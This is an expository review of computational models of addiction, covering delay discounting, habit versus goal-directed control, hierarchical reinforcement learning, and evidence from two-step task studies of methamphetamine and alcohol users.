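Economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy based their 1988 theory of rational addiction on exponential discounting. Past use adds to a stock that lowers later well-being but makes further use more valuable. The person foresees both effects and follows the plan with the highest discounted value. Suppose a dose is worth 10 now and causes harm worth 20 a year later. A person with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 values the harm at 18 today and abstains, while a person with a factor of 0.4 values it at 8 and takes the dose.

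The theory predicts that steep discounters are more likely to become addicted, and that announcing a future price rise will reduce use today. But it has trouble explaining failed attempts to cut down, which are one of the DSM-5 criteria, because an exponential discounter does not plan to abstain and then change her mind without new information.

Such reversals are central to the psychiatrist George Ainslie's account of addiction. *Vulnerabilities to addiction must have their impact through the common currency* (Ainslie, 2008) replies to Redish and colleagues' list of possible faults. Ainslie argues that each fault needs to explain why the addictive activity is preferred only temporarily, and that hyperbolic discounting already does. He accepts that drugs acting directly on dopamine may strengthen short-term motivation further, but regards addictions as the most conspicuous cases of a broad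 human tendency that also includes overeating and watching too much television. This makes gambling easier to explain than in Redish's 2004 model, but a tendency that everyone shares cannot explain why only some people become addicted.

Ainslie also describes self-control as bargaining with one's future self. If a person treats today's choice as a precedent for later ones, she is choosing between two series of rewards. Suppose the choice between 50 now and 100 in 30 days comes up five times, once every 60 days. With k = 0.05, the five smaller rewards are together worth 78.5 today and the five larger ones 85.5. She therefore waits, although she would take the 50 if she considered only the first choice. Grouping does not change an exponential discounter's preference, because it multiplies both values by the same factor.

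This kind of self-control depends on the person believing that today's choice predicts later ones, so a single lapse can undo it. Ainslie uses a similar feedback loop to explain sudden craving. A reminder of the drug slightly raises a person's estimate of how likely she is to relapse, the higher estimate increases her craving, and the craving makes relapse even more likely. He does not quantify this process.

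Another solution is precommitment, which means removing the tempting option in advance. In the first example, the person would be glad to give up the 50 while it is still 60 days away. *Don't Let Me Do That!* examines TD-learning models of precommitment.

### A hyperbola from many exponential learners

Hyperbolic discounting is hard to combine with TD learning, which passes value back one state at a time. With k = 0.05, a reward of 100 that is 30 days away is worth 40 under hyperbolic discounting. A learner that applies the hyperbolic formula separately to each one-day step divides the reward by 1.05 thirty times, which gives 23. This discounting is exponential, so it does not produce preference reversals.

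Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, propose that the brain runs many exponential learners in parallel, each with its own γ and its own stored values. The learners vote on what to do, so behaviour reflects their average. If their discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of a reward of 1 after t steps is

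∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t)

Averaging the values of many exponential discounters, with discount factors (γ) spread evenly between 0 and 1, produces a hyperbolic discount curve with a k of 1 per step. For example, five learners with γ of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give a reward of 1 an average value of 0.5 when it is one step away and 0.076 when it is ten steps away. At ten steps, the learner with the highest γ accounts for 92% of the average. The average falls quickly at first because the values of the low-γ learners soon approach zero, and then more slowly because most of what remains comes from the high-γ learners.

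Each learner must keep its own values. When Kurth-Nelson and Redish made the learners share one set of values, discounting became exponential again over a chain of states. They also found that the whole agent discounted faster when they added impatient learners and more slowly when they added patient ones. By the same mathematics, a k of 0.05 per day requires an average γ of about 0.95, and a k of 0.1 requires about 0.91, so a modest shift among the learners can double k.

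The model predicts the same hyperbola whether a delay is one long wait or a series of short ones, whereas a learner that applies the hyperbola at each step should discount the series much faster. Kurth-Nelson and Redish considered the evidence on this unsettled. They cited brain-imaging studies in which different parts of the striatum, a region that receives dopamine, seemed to discount at different rates. The model explains how steep discounting could arise, but not why drug users' learners would discount more steeply than other people's.

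### Differences between drug users and controls

MacKillop, Amlung and colleagues (2011), in *Delayed reward discounting and addictive behavior*, pooled studies comparing people with addictive behaviours to controls. They expressed differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* reports their estimates as 0.87 for stimulant dependence and 0.76 for opiate dependence. It also describes an early study in which heroin users' discount rates were twice those of controls. Doubling the discount rate k from 0.025 to 0.05 lowers the value of 100 in 30 days from 57 to 40, so 50 now becomes the better choice.

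A later meta-analysis, *Substance related disorders are associated with impaired valuation of delayed gratification* (Kluwe-Schiavon, Viola et al., 2020), covers 49 comparisons from 39 studies and excludes nicotine and gambling. People with substance use disorders discounted more steeply than controls by 0.70 standard deviations (95% CI 0.19 to 1.22), but the paper's discussion gives the effect as 0.305 without explaining the difference. If discount rates follow a bell curve in both groups, the groups overlap heavily with either figure, and a randomly chosen user would discount more steeply than a randomly chosen control about 69% of the time with an effect of 0.70 and 59% with 0.305.

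Differences among drugs are less certain. Kluwe-Schiavon and colleagues found no significant effect for cannabis, but they had only three studies with 135 users. Cocaine had a larger effect than other stimulants, but only four studies covered those other drugs. In *Differential Contribution of Drug Classes to Impulsive Behaviors*, Díaz-López, Lozano and colleagues (2026) reviewed the previous five years of research and found steeper discounting in cocaine, opioid and alcohol use disorders, with mixed results for nicotine. They warn that roughly 70 to 95% of patients use more than one substance, so a study of "cocaine users" rarely isolates the effect of cocaine.

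Not every recent study finds a difference in discounting. In *Decomposing decision mechanisms in female substance use disorder* (2025), average ln(k) for gains did not differ significantly between women with a substance use disorder (4.40) and controls (4.37).

The meta-analysis also found that the difference was larger in samples with psychiatric illness alongside the substance disorder. The results for length of use are harder to interpret. The difference was larger when participants had spent a larger share of their lives using, which Kluwe-Schiavon and colleagues interpret as an effect of starting early. But it was smaller in samples with more years of use, the opposite of what one would expect if each year of drug use made discounting steeper.

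### Discounting before drug use

If steep discounting helps cause addiction, it should appear before drug use begins. If drug use causes steep discounting, as it does in the model by Dezfouli and colleagues by raising the reward baseline, the discount rate k should increase as use continues.

*Time-discounting and tobacco smoking* describes three longitudinal studies in which steep discounters were more likely to start smoking. In one study of 947 young people, each additional standard deviation of discounting raised the odds of starting by 11%.

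Dali, Poulton and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectories of delay discounting and smoking from adolescence to young adulthood*, followed 1,668 people in four European countries from age 14 to 22. People who had never smoked were 7% more likely to start smoking occasionally when ln(k) was one unit higher, which corresponds to a discount rate k about 2.7 times as large. Dali and colleagues conclude that discounting did not predict the move from occasional to daily smoking. However, the estimate for that step was slightly larger, at 9%, but less precise, with a confidence interval from 1% lower to 21% higher. The study therefore does not show that discounting matters less once someone has started smoking.

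Smoking did not predict later changes in discounting. This is some evidence against the idea that smoking makes people impatient, but the estimate was very imprecise.

Discounting did not predict who would start using a substance in a larger and younger American sample. Gilman, Potter and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 11,527 children first tested at about age ten in *Impulsivity-related predictors of adolescent substance use initiation*. Only about 3% had tried more than a sip of alcohol, a puff of nicotine or cannabis, or any other drug by the third year. With so few users, even a sample of 5,000 would have had about a 30% chance of detecting an effect of the size they estimated for discounting. The result does not rule out a small effect, but it shows that a discounting test is of little use for identifying children at risk. A questionnaire on rule-breaking and aggressive behaviour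 predicted substance use better.

Family studies also suggest that steep discounting can precede addiction. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of environmental disadvantage* pooled four studies and found that children of parents with substance use disorders discounted more steeply than other children (d = 0.32). The children could have acquired this through their genes or their surroundings. *Reward-Related Decision-Making in Current and Past Disordered Gambling* describes studies in which rats that preferred immediate rewards were more likely to take cocaine or nicotine.

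### Discounting after people stop

Comparing current and former users cannot show whether discounting returns to normal after people quit, because steep discounters may be less likely to quit. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* raises this problem about an early study that found normal discount rates in former users, but it also cites a later study in which successful treatment brought discounting closer to normal.

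Evidence is mixed on whether people who have stopped using drugs discount less the longer they abstain. *Neurocognitive Impulsivity in Opiate Users at Different Lengths of Abstinence* found no relation between discounting and time since last use. In *Impulsivity in abstinent alcohol and polydrug dependence*, former users of several drugs discounted less if they had abstained longer. Neither study followed people over time.

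Treatment studies are more informative because they measure the same people before and after treatment. According to *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, most find that discounting of money stays the same even when drug use falls substantially, so people can evidently use less without a lasting change in their discount rate, k. In one exception, a treatment for opioid use lowered both drug use and discounting, but the drop in discounting did not predict who became abstinent.

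Voucher programmes for abstinence (contingency management) may work by shortening the delay before abstinence is rewarded. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.05 per day, a benefit worth 100 in six months is worth only 10 today, while a voucher for 20 tomorrow is worth about 19. A steep discounter may therefore respond well to vouchers even if their discount rate doesn't change.

### Imagining the future

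Experiments that lower the discount rate, k, most directly test whether discounting affects drug use. Some use episodic future thinking, in which people vividly imagine positive events that are likely to happen to them. In *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use*, Chen, Wang and Fan (2026) suggest that this makes people look further ahead and makes later events seem more concrete.

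In the preprint *Episodic Future Thinking as an Intervention for Alcohol Use Disorder*, Fontes, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026) tested the method on adults who wanted to drink less but had no immediate plans for treatment. They randomly assigned 34 people to imagine future events and 30 to recall events from the past two days. Each person received text-message reminders of these events twice a day for about four weeks and reported how much they drank. In two laboratory sessions, descriptions of the events also appeared above the choices in the discounting task.

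The future-thinking group discounted less than the control group in those two sessions. The groups did not differ when tested without the descriptions on screen, at the end of the programme and a month later. Drinks per day still fell during the programme in the future-thinking group but not in the control group, so a lasting change in k cannot explain the reduction. Each text message might have lowered k briefly, but nobody measured discounting at those times.

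Fontes and colleagues also asked participants how many drinks they would buy at different prices. The answers did not change significantly, even with the descriptions on screen, so a lower value for alcohol does not explain the result either. Imagining the future might have reminded people that they wanted to drink less without changing how they discount. Participants reported their own drinking, and the researchers abandoned their planned analysis of breath samples because too many were missing.

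A second preprint, *Episodic future thinking decreases cocaine consumption among individuals with cocaine use disorder* (Fontes, Tegge and colleagues, 2026), reports similar results from a pilot trial. Discounting and cocaine use both fell among the 41 people assigned to future thinking but not among the 39 controls, again without a clear change in hypothetical demand. Both trials support the treatment more than they support the theory, because an intervention can change discounting and drug use without one change causing the other. A stronger test of the theory would measure k several times a day and check whether it falls before drug use does.

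### What a steep k could mean

Most studies use hypothetical money, which people might treat less seriously than real payments, though several studies found similar choices with both. *Exploring the relationship between delay discounting and physical activity* cites a meta-analysis suggesting that real rewards could strengthen the link between discounting and cannabis use, so hypothetical tasks may understate some differences. Money may also be the wrong reward to test, since a treatment could change how people discount a drug without changing how they discount money.

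Careless choices can also distort the estimate of k. If most controls almost always wait for the larger sum, a drug user who often answers at random will seem more impatient than the controls. *Deconstructing delay discounting in human cocaine addiction using computational modeling and neuroimaging* estimates discounting separately from choice sharpness (how consistently a person chooses the option they value more). Its model explained cocaine users' choices better than the standard hyperbolic model.

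Income is a more serious problem. Someone whose rent is due on Friday has good reason to take 50 dollars today, whatever her general attitude to the future. Researchers can adjust for income, as Fontes and colleagues did in the alcohol trial, but this does not account for debts or urgent bills. But poverty is unlikely to explain the drop in discounting when future events were on screen, because the same people discounted more steeply in other sessions.

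A high k could also reflect doubt that the later payment will arrive. Someone who does not discount, but thinks there is a 3% chance each day that the payment will be cancelled, also values 100 in 30 days at about 40. If she is unsure of the daily risk, averaging over the possibilities gives a curve that is steep at first and then flatter, for the same mathematical reason as in Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model. People who do not expect to live long, or whose plans often fail, could therefore have a high k without any fault in how they value the future.

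In experiments, opioid-dependent people discounted money more steeply when mildly deprived of opioids. A few hours without the drug are unlikely to change a person's income or trust in the researchers, so at least part of the discount rate k depends on the person's current state. Distrust may still contribute to the average difference in k between drug users and controls. Studies could test this by asking participants how likely they think each payment is, or by paying the delayed sums reliably for a while and then measuring k again.

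## How control could shift from planning to habit

In the discounting models, a drug user weighs later harm in each decision, but too lightly. Alternatively, the user may stop weighing that harm after long use. A familiar cue, such as the corner where a dealer stands, could then trigger drug seeking without any estimate of the consequences.

### From action to habit to compulsion

Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins, neuroscientists at Cambridge, proposed in 2005 that drug seeking begins as goal-directed action, which a person takes because she expects and wants the drug. With repetition, it becomes a habit that drug cues trigger. In some people it then becomes compulsive and continues despite serious harm. They proposed that, as this happens, control of drug seeking shifts from the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, to the dorsal striatum above it.

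Everitt and Robbins (2016), in *Drug Addiction*, review a decade of research on this proposal and stress that habit alone does not produce compulsion. Habits handle routine tasks efficiently, and most are harmless. A commuter who absent-mindedly drives towards the office on a Saturday is acting out of habit, but she will turn back if she meets a roadblock.

In experiments that Everitt and Robbins describe, rats with a short history of cocaine use all stopped seeking the drug when shocks began, but about 20% of those with a long history carried on. If long training makes drug seeking habitual in most rats, something else must explain why only some persist despite shocks. Everitt (2014), in *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*, suggests that the prefrontal cortex loses control over the habit. *Does compulsion explain addiction?* accepts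 that the theory may fit some animal studies, but argues that in people a shift to habit need not lead to compulsion.

Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt (2020), in *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, apply the habit account to drug seeking rather than drug taking. In a test of compulsive seeking, a rat presses a seeking lever to gain access to a second lever, which delivers the drug. Half of the completed attempts on the seeking lever end in a shock, but the drug is never paired with one. They suggest that compulsive taking may instead reflect an imbalance between brain circuits for reward and aversion. The large cocaine study paired shocks with infusions, so it measured compulsive taking.

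Everitt and Robbins cite experiments on rats as evidence that control shifts between brain regions. When researchers blocked dopamine in the inner (dorsomedial) part of the dorsal striatum, cocaine seeking was impaired early in training but not later. Blocking it in the outer (dorsolateral) part impaired seeking only later in training. In another experiment, researchers damaged the core of the accumbens on one side of the brain and blocked dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum on the other, so that neither side had a complete route between the two regions. This reduced well-established cocaine seeking but not newly learned seeking.

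Control of food seeking also shifts towards the dorsolateral striatum with practice, so the shift alone is not a sign of addiction. A theory of addiction has to explain what normally causes the shift and how a drug could change it.

### Practice and uncertainty

Daw, Niv and Dayan offered a mathematical explanation of the normal shift in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). They linked model-based control to the prefrontal cortex and model-free control to the dorsolateral striatum. In their model, each system estimates an action's value, and the variance of each estimate measures its uncertainty. The estimate with the lower variance guides the choice, even if the other estimate is higher.

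Uncertainty here means not knowing a value, which is different from risk. A gambler who knows that a machine pays out exactly half the time is certain of its value, although she cannot predict the next payout.

Planning uses experience efficiently, because learning something new about one situation can immediately change the estimated value of every action that leads there. New information reaches stored values only one step back at a time, so they are unreliable early in training. But planning also introduces error, because the brain cannot examine every possible future. This error grows with each step of the search, while looking up a stored value adds almost none of it.

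Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then check a food tray. For illustration, let the variance of a stored value after n rewarded trials be 200/n, and let the variance of a planned value be 50/n plus 2 for each step to the food. The lever press is two steps from the food, so the variance of its planned value is 50/n + 4.

| Rewarded trials | Variance of the stored value | Variance of the planned value | Control of the lever press |
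|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 14 | planning |
| 10 | 20 | 9 | planning |
| 25 | 8 | 6 | planning |
| 38 | 5.26 | 5.32 | stored value |
| 50 | 4 | 5 | stored value |

Stored values begin to control the rat's choices on trial 38. If the experimenter then makes the food unpleasant, the rat keeps pressing the lever because the lever's stored value has not changed.

Checking the tray is only one step from the food, so the variance of its planned value is 50/n + 2. Daw and colleagues also assume that the world may change, which makes old experience less relevant. If only the latest 50 trials count, the variance for the tray never falls below 4 for the stored value and 3 for the planned one, so planning keeps control. Planning also keeps control of the lever press if the rat divides those 50 trials equally between two actions that earn different foods. With 25 trials for each action, the variance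 is 8 for the stored value and 6 for the planned one.

The same pattern appears in experiments with food. After long training, rats keep pressing a lever for a devalued food, unless they have learned two actions for two foods. Checking the food tray stays sensitive to devaluation. The evidence for this is weaker, because the effect in the main experiment was significant only when the researchers combined several groups of rats. Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce the overall pattern, without trying to match the numerical results.

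In this theory, habit can be rational, because the planning and habit systems pursue the same rewards and the habit system's stored values take over when they are likely to be more accurate. The theory also implies that buying the same drug from the same dealer should become habitual sooner than buying it in changing circumstances.

### The cost of planning

Planning also takes time, during which an animal could be collecting rewards. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* therefore proposes that animals plan only when the expected benefit exceeds this cost:

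VPI > R̄τ

VPI, the value of perfect information, is how much the animal can expect its choice to improve from knowing the true values of its options. R̄ is the average reward per unit of time, and τ is the time planning takes. The model assumes for simplicity that planning gives perfect information.

Suppose a rat can press lever A, which gives a reward of 1 unless it has stopped working (a 10% chance), or lever B, which always gives 0.6. Without planning, the rat presses A. Planning would gain it 0.6 in the 10% of cases where A has failed, so the value of perfect information (VPI) is 0.06. If the average reward is 0.02 per second and planning takes two seconds, the rat forgoes 0.04 by planning, so planning is worthwhile. Once experience has lowered the chance of failure to 5%, the VPI is only 0.03, and the rat acts from habit.

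The cost-benefit rule differs from the uncertainty rule when one option is far better than the others. Under the uncertainty rule, doubt about exactly how good that option is can keep planning in control, but under the cost-benefit rule this doubt matters only if resolving it could change the choice. The cost-benefit rule also predicts more habitual behaviour where rewards come quickly, because each second of planning means forgoing more reward.

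### Where a drug could tip the balance

Simon and Daw note in *Dual-System Learning Models and Drugs of Abuse* that researchers often think addictive drugs act specifically on the habit system, because both drugs and model-free learning are closely linked to dopamine. In the arbitration models, however, a drug could inflate stored values, impair planning, make planning more demanding or disrupt arbitration between the two systems.

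Under the uncertainty rule, inflated stored values like those in Redish's 2004 model would not bring on habit sooner, because control does not depend on which estimate is higher. They would make drug habits stronger than other habits, but only after practice had put stored values in control. A drug value that kept growing might even delay the shift to habit, if large recent errors made the brain less certain of that value. Under the cost-benefit rule, inflation does favour habit, because planning is unlikely to change the choice when the drug seems much better than anything else. Under both rules, the effect of inflation should be specific to the drug.

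Impaired planning should make behaviour more habitual for every reward. In the worked example, when the search error doubles to 4 per step, stored values take over the lever press after 19 trials instead of 38. Tray checking, which had stayed under planning, becomes habitual after 38 trials. Everitt and Robbins cite a pooled analysis of brain scans from 494 stimulant-dependent people and 428 controls. The stimulant-dependent group had less grey matter in several regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex. This is consistent with impaired planning, but the difference could have preceded the drug use. A model by Piray and colleagues combines disrupted planning with faster habit learning.

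If planning is still accurate but costs more, people should plan well when calm and unhurried, and rely on habits when craving or short of time. *The detrimental effects of emotional process dysregulation on decision-making in substance dependence* suggests this could be because some prefrontal regions needed for planning also regulate craving and anxiety. In the two-lever example, if craving doubled the planning time to four seconds, the cost would rise to 0.08 and the rat would act from habit straight away. A drug that raised the average reward R̄ would have a similar effect. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on the competition*, which uses the same rule, reports that the choice of system depends heavily on the search cost. If this cost is too low, habit may never take over.

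A fault in arbitration could give stored values too much control even if both systems worked normally. If the brain underestimated the variance of stored values by half, they would take over the lever press after 13 trials. The person would then predict the drug's consequences correctly but act as if she had not. Daw and colleagues expect neurons in the planning system to reflect its preference even when stored values control behaviour, so recordings could reveal this mismatch. But ordinary overtraining produces the same mismatch, so evidence for a faulty arbiter would have to show that stored values take over before they are reliable. The fault could lie in the infralimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, since damage there puts overtrained habits back under the planning system's control.

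Researchers cannot distinguish these faults using outcome devaluation alone, because each can make drug seeking insensitive to the drug's current value. They would also need to compare drugs with food, and the same people when calm and when craving.

### A drug signal that builds up through a hierarchy

People with addictions sometimes strongly pursue a drug that they report valuing little. Keramati and Gutkin (2012), in *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*, call this the "self-described mistake". They explain it with a decision hierarchy, an early version of the one in their 2013 model.

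Making tea involves boiling water and putting tea in the pot, and each of these steps consists of smaller movements. Getting a drug can be broken down in the same way. In the model, each level of this hierarchy stores its own value for the choice, with the ventral striatum handling abstract plans and the dorsolateral striatum handling detailed movements. Dopamine spirals connect the ventral striatum, through the midbrain dopamine neurons, to progressively more dorsal regions. Values for abstract plans form quickly because a whole plan counts as a single step, and the spirals let these values guide the slower learning of movements.

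When a movement completes a plan, the prediction error at level n is

δₙ = rₙ + (Qₙ₊₁ − rₙ₊₁) − Qₙ + D

Q is the stored value of an action in a given state, and level n + 1 is one step more abstract than level n. The term in brackets is the later reward expected at the more abstract level. D, the drug's dopamine surge, is zero for natural rewards. If the whole reward arrives as the plan is completed, r is the same at both levels and cancels out:

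δₙ = Qₙ₊₁ − Qₙ + D

The error reaches zero when Qₙ is D higher than Qₙ₊₁, which is the gap between levels mentioned earlier. Keramati and Gutkin's simulations used a reward of 10, a D of 2 and later a punishment of −16, which brings the total outcome to −6. The table shows the values that five levels would settle at if the surge also adds D at the top.

| Level | Drug | Drug with punishment | Food | Food with punishment |
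|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most abstract plan | 12 | −4 | 10 | −6 |
| Second level | 14 | −2 | 10 | −6 |
| Third level | 16 | 0 | 10 | −6 |
| Fourth level | 18 | 2 | 10 | −6 |
| Single movements | 20 | 4 | 10 | −6 |

The level with the least uncertainty controls behaviour. Abstract levels control it early on because they learn quickly, but they represent the world too coarsely to become very precise, so control passes to the detailed levels with practice. Punishment early in drug use therefore stops the behaviour, because the abstract value turns negative while the abstract level is still in control. After long use, the value at the level of movements stays positive despite the same punishment, and the person continues. If what she says about the drug reflects the abstract level, she will say that she does not want it, but this link between speech and abstract values is an assumption of the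 model.

A severe enough punishment would also stop the model's compulsive behaviour. In this example, a punishment worse than −20 would make the drug's value negative even at the lowest level. The punishment needed would increase with the number of levels that rely on stored values.

Keramati and Gutkin also apply the model to a 2012 experiment by Willuhn and colleagues, who measured dopamine responses to cocaine cues in rats over three weeks. The responses appeared early in the ventral striatum but only later in the dorsolateral striatum, and the dorsolateral responses did not develop on the side of the brain where the ventral striatum was damaged. This is good evidence that the ventral region influences the dorsal one, but weaker evidence that a drug signal builds up between them, because the model's detailed levels also learn slowly about natural rewards.

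The model predicts that if researchers add a strong punishment after long cocaine training, the cue will lower dopamine below its resting level in the ventral striatum but still raise it in the dorsolateral striatum. This prediction assumes that the brain treats punishment simply as negative reward, which Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge is controversial.

### When getting a drug requires planning

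Redish points out that a person who robs a convenience store to buy drugs is not following a well-practised routine. The robbery is a particular problem for Keramati and Gutkin's model, in which the drug's value is lowest at the abstract level where a person would plan the robbery. With the punishment shown in the table, that level would reject the drug. The psychologist Lee Hogarth rejects the habit account of addiction altogether.

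Keramati and Gutkin reply that habit and planning can operate at different levels of the same behaviour. A person could use planning for the most abstract choices and stored values for the levels below. A drug user might then plan how to get money but prepare the dose out of habit. This explains how flexible and automatic behaviour can occur together, but not why someone would plan to get a drug she does not want.

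A habit could also operate at the top of the hierarchy. A cue might trigger the abstract choice to get heroin, and planning would then work out how. This would explain addiction only if the value were inflated at the abstract level, but that is where Keramati and Gutkin's model has the least inflation.

Daw and colleagues describe another way to combine the systems, in which a person plans a few steps ahead and uses a stored value for everything beyond. She could plan a robbery in detail up to getting the drug, then rely on the drug's inflated stored value. She would be flexible about how to get the drug but slow to respond if it lost its value. Researchers could test this by devaluing a drug and then blocking the usual way of getting it. Someone who planned all the way to the drug's effects should give up, while someone who relied on its stored value should look for another way to get it.

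## Measuring goal-directed control in drug users and animals

If addiction shifts control from planning to habit, people with addictions should plan less than other people, even in tasks unrelated to drugs. Researchers have tested this in two main ways. In the two-step task, they use a long series of small choices to estimate how much a person plans. In outcome devaluation, they make a reward worthless and check whether a person or animal still works for it.

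### The two-step task

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task in 2011. In one version, a player chooses one of two rockets, which flies to a planet. The player then chooses one of the two aliens on that planet, and the alien may give a reward. The blue rocket flies to the red planet on 70% of trips (a common transition) and to the purple planet on 30% (a rare transition). The green rocket has the opposite percentages. Each alien's chance of giving a reward drifts between 25% and 75% over about 200 trials, so the player has to keep learning which alien is best.

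Suppose the blue rocket makes a rare trip to the purple planet, and an alien there gives a reward. A player using model-free control takes the blue rocket again, because the reward strengthens the choice that came before it. A player using model-based control switches to the green rocket, because she wants to return to the same alien and knows that the green rocket usually flies there.

| Last trial | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
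|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeat | repeat |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, reward | repeat | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | repeat |

Most people mix the two strategies, so researchers usually fit a model that gives each rocket a weighted value:

Q = wQ(model-based) + (1 − w)Q(model-free)

Q(model-free) is the value stored for the rocket. Q(model-based) is 0.7 times the value of the best alien on the planet the rocket usually reaches, plus 0.3 times the value of the best alien on the other planet. The weight w is 1 for a player who only plans and 0 for a player who only uses stored values.

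Suppose all values start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. The reward on the purple planet raises that alien's value to 0.75. If the whole prediction error also reaches the rocket, the blue rocket's stored value rises to 0.75, while the green rocket's stays at 0.5. The values calculated by planning, however, are 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 for the blue rocket and 0.675 for the green one. The green rocket has the higher combined value only if w is above about 0.71. With a w of 0.35, which is typical of healthy volunteers in one of the studies below, the combined values are 0.69 for the blue rocket and 0.56 for the green one. Such a player will usually repeat her choice, but less reliably than someone with a lower w.

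Because w measures the balance between planning and stored values, a low w can reflect weak planning, strong stored values, or both. If planning has a strength of 1 and stored values have a strength of 2, w is 1/3. Either halving the strength of planning or doubling the strength of stored values lowers w to 1/5. Some newer studies therefore estimate the two strengths separately.

### Methamphetamine

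In *Disorders of compulsivity*, Voon, Derbyshire and colleagues (2014) gave the task to five groups and compared each group with about three times as many healthy volunteers.

| Group | People | w in the group | w in controls | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine dependence, now abstinent | 22 | 0.224 | 0.347 | 0.029 |
| Alcohol dependence, now abstinent | 30 | 0.315 | 0.331 | 0.768 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 32 | 0.239 | 0.333 | 0.044 |
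| Obesity with binge eating | 31 | 0.242 | 0.343 | 0.035 |
| Obesity without binge eating | 31 | 0.312 | 0.345 | 0.504 |

The methamphetamine group had a lower w than its controls, while the alcohol group did not differ. The groups with obsessive-compulsive disorder and binge eating also had a low w, so the reduction, if real, is not specific to drugs. None of these three differences would remain significant after a strict correction for five comparisons, which requires p below 0.01. Careless play is unlikely to explain the methamphetamine result, because this group chose more randomly than controls between the second-stage options but not at the first stage, where w is measured.

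Voon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether habits were stronger or planning was weaker. Robinson, Mahlberg and colleagues addressed this in *Model‐based and model‐free mechanisms in methamphetamine use disorder* (2023) by estimating the two strengths separately in 30 people starting treatment and 31 controls. They matched the groups closely for age, education, verbal IQ and social background. They think the earlier study found a difference partly because its controls were more intelligent and many came from another place.

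Methamphetamine users and controls showed no detectable difference in planning, but this null result is weak. The data were only about 1.8 times as likely if the groups planned equally as if they differed. The users relied less on stored values than controls did, which is the opposite of what a habit theory predicts. If planning was equally strong in both groups, the users' w (the weight on planning relative to stored values) would be higher than the controls', making the users look more goal-directed.

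Even the difference in stored values is less clear in the raw choices. According to the fitted odds, users repeated their first choice about 77% of the time after a reward and 68% after no reward, compared with 91% and 81% for controls. A reward raised repetition by nine or ten percentage points in both groups, so their responses to reward differ only if the effect is measured in odds. More obviously, users switched more often than controls whether or not they were rewarded. Six weeks later, the 23 users who returned repeated rewarded choices more often than before, but the fitted strengths gave no evidence that the gap between the groups had changed.

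The controls in this study hardly planned (p = 0.056 for any sign of planning). Participants earned only points, and people who plan do not reliably earn more in the standard two-step task. If healthy people have little reason to plan, researchers cannot easily tell whether drug users have lost the ability.

Robinson and colleagues also describe an experiment that tested rats before they received methamphetamine and again after five days without it. Both planning and model-free learning were weaker after the drug. Rats with poor model-free learning before the drug later took more of it. Testing the same animals before and after the drug gives better evidence of its effects than comparing users with non-users. The results suggest that methamphetamine impairs both kinds of learning, with no sign that it strengthens habits.

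### Alcohol

Sebold, Deserno and colleagues (2014), in *Model-Based and Model-Free Decisions in Alcohol Dependence*, compared 26 recently detoxified patients with 26 controls. The patients planned less, mainly after trials without a reward, but did not rely more on stored values. The difference in planning was significant only in a one-tailed test, for which researchers must predict in advance which group will score lower. It also disappeared when the researchers adjusted for a test of mental speed, on which the patients were slower. This adjustment could hide a real effect if heavy drinking reduces planning by slowing thought. But in that case alcohol would be impairing thinking in general, and the habit system need not be involved.

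A larger study by an overlapping team did not confirm the difference. *When habits are dangerous* (Sebold, Nebe and colleagues, 2017) tested 90 detoxified patients and 96 controls and followed the patients for 48 weeks, during which 53 relapsed. According to the review *Addiction as Learned Behavior Patterns*, the patients showed no overall reduction in planning, and those who relapsed did not plan less than those who stayed abstinent. Neither finding supports the simple theory that weak planning leads to relapse.

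Among the patients who relapsed, however, those who expected the most benefits from alcohol, such as relaxation or a good mood, planned the least. Abstinent patients and controls showed the opposite pattern. Planning may therefore matter mainly for people who find alcohol very attractive, but another study would have to confirm this combined effect. The analysis of w also left out 43 of the 186 people because the model described their choices no better than chance. If they included some of the people with the most trouble planning, leaving them out could have hidden a deficit.

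Results from people without a diagnosis are mixed. *The involuntary nature of binge drinking* reports a lower w in severe binge drinkers, who had been drunk at least once a week for six months. *Risk Factors for Addiction and Their Association with Model-Based Behavioral Control* reports no difference in planning or the use of stored values in adults whose fathers were dependent on alcohol. This does not support the idea that weak planning is an inherited risk for alcohol dependence.

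In *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, Gillan and colleagues (2016) tested nearly 2,000 people online without selecting them by diagnosis. Weak planning was most closely related to a combination of compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts, which included symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder, eating disorders and alcohol problems. People with the same diagnosis differ in how compulsive they are, which could explain why comparisons based on a single diagnosis give inconsistent results. But a correlation with questionnaire scores in the general population is only indirect evidence about addiction.

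### Planning when it pays

Under the cost-benefit rule for choosing between planning and habit, people should plan more when more is at stake. *Impaired arbitration between reward-related decision-making strategies in Alcohol Users* (Ramakrishnan, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) tested this using a version of the task in which planning earns more, with rewards multiplied by five on half of the trials. The study compared 47 people who drank at least several times a month with 34 who drank less than once a month or not at all.

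Overall, the groups did not differ in w or in the rewards they earned. The non-drinkers planned more when the stakes were high (p = 0.016), while the drinkers did not (p = 0.611), and this effect of stakes differed significantly between the groups. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that drinkers adjust their strategy less flexibly.

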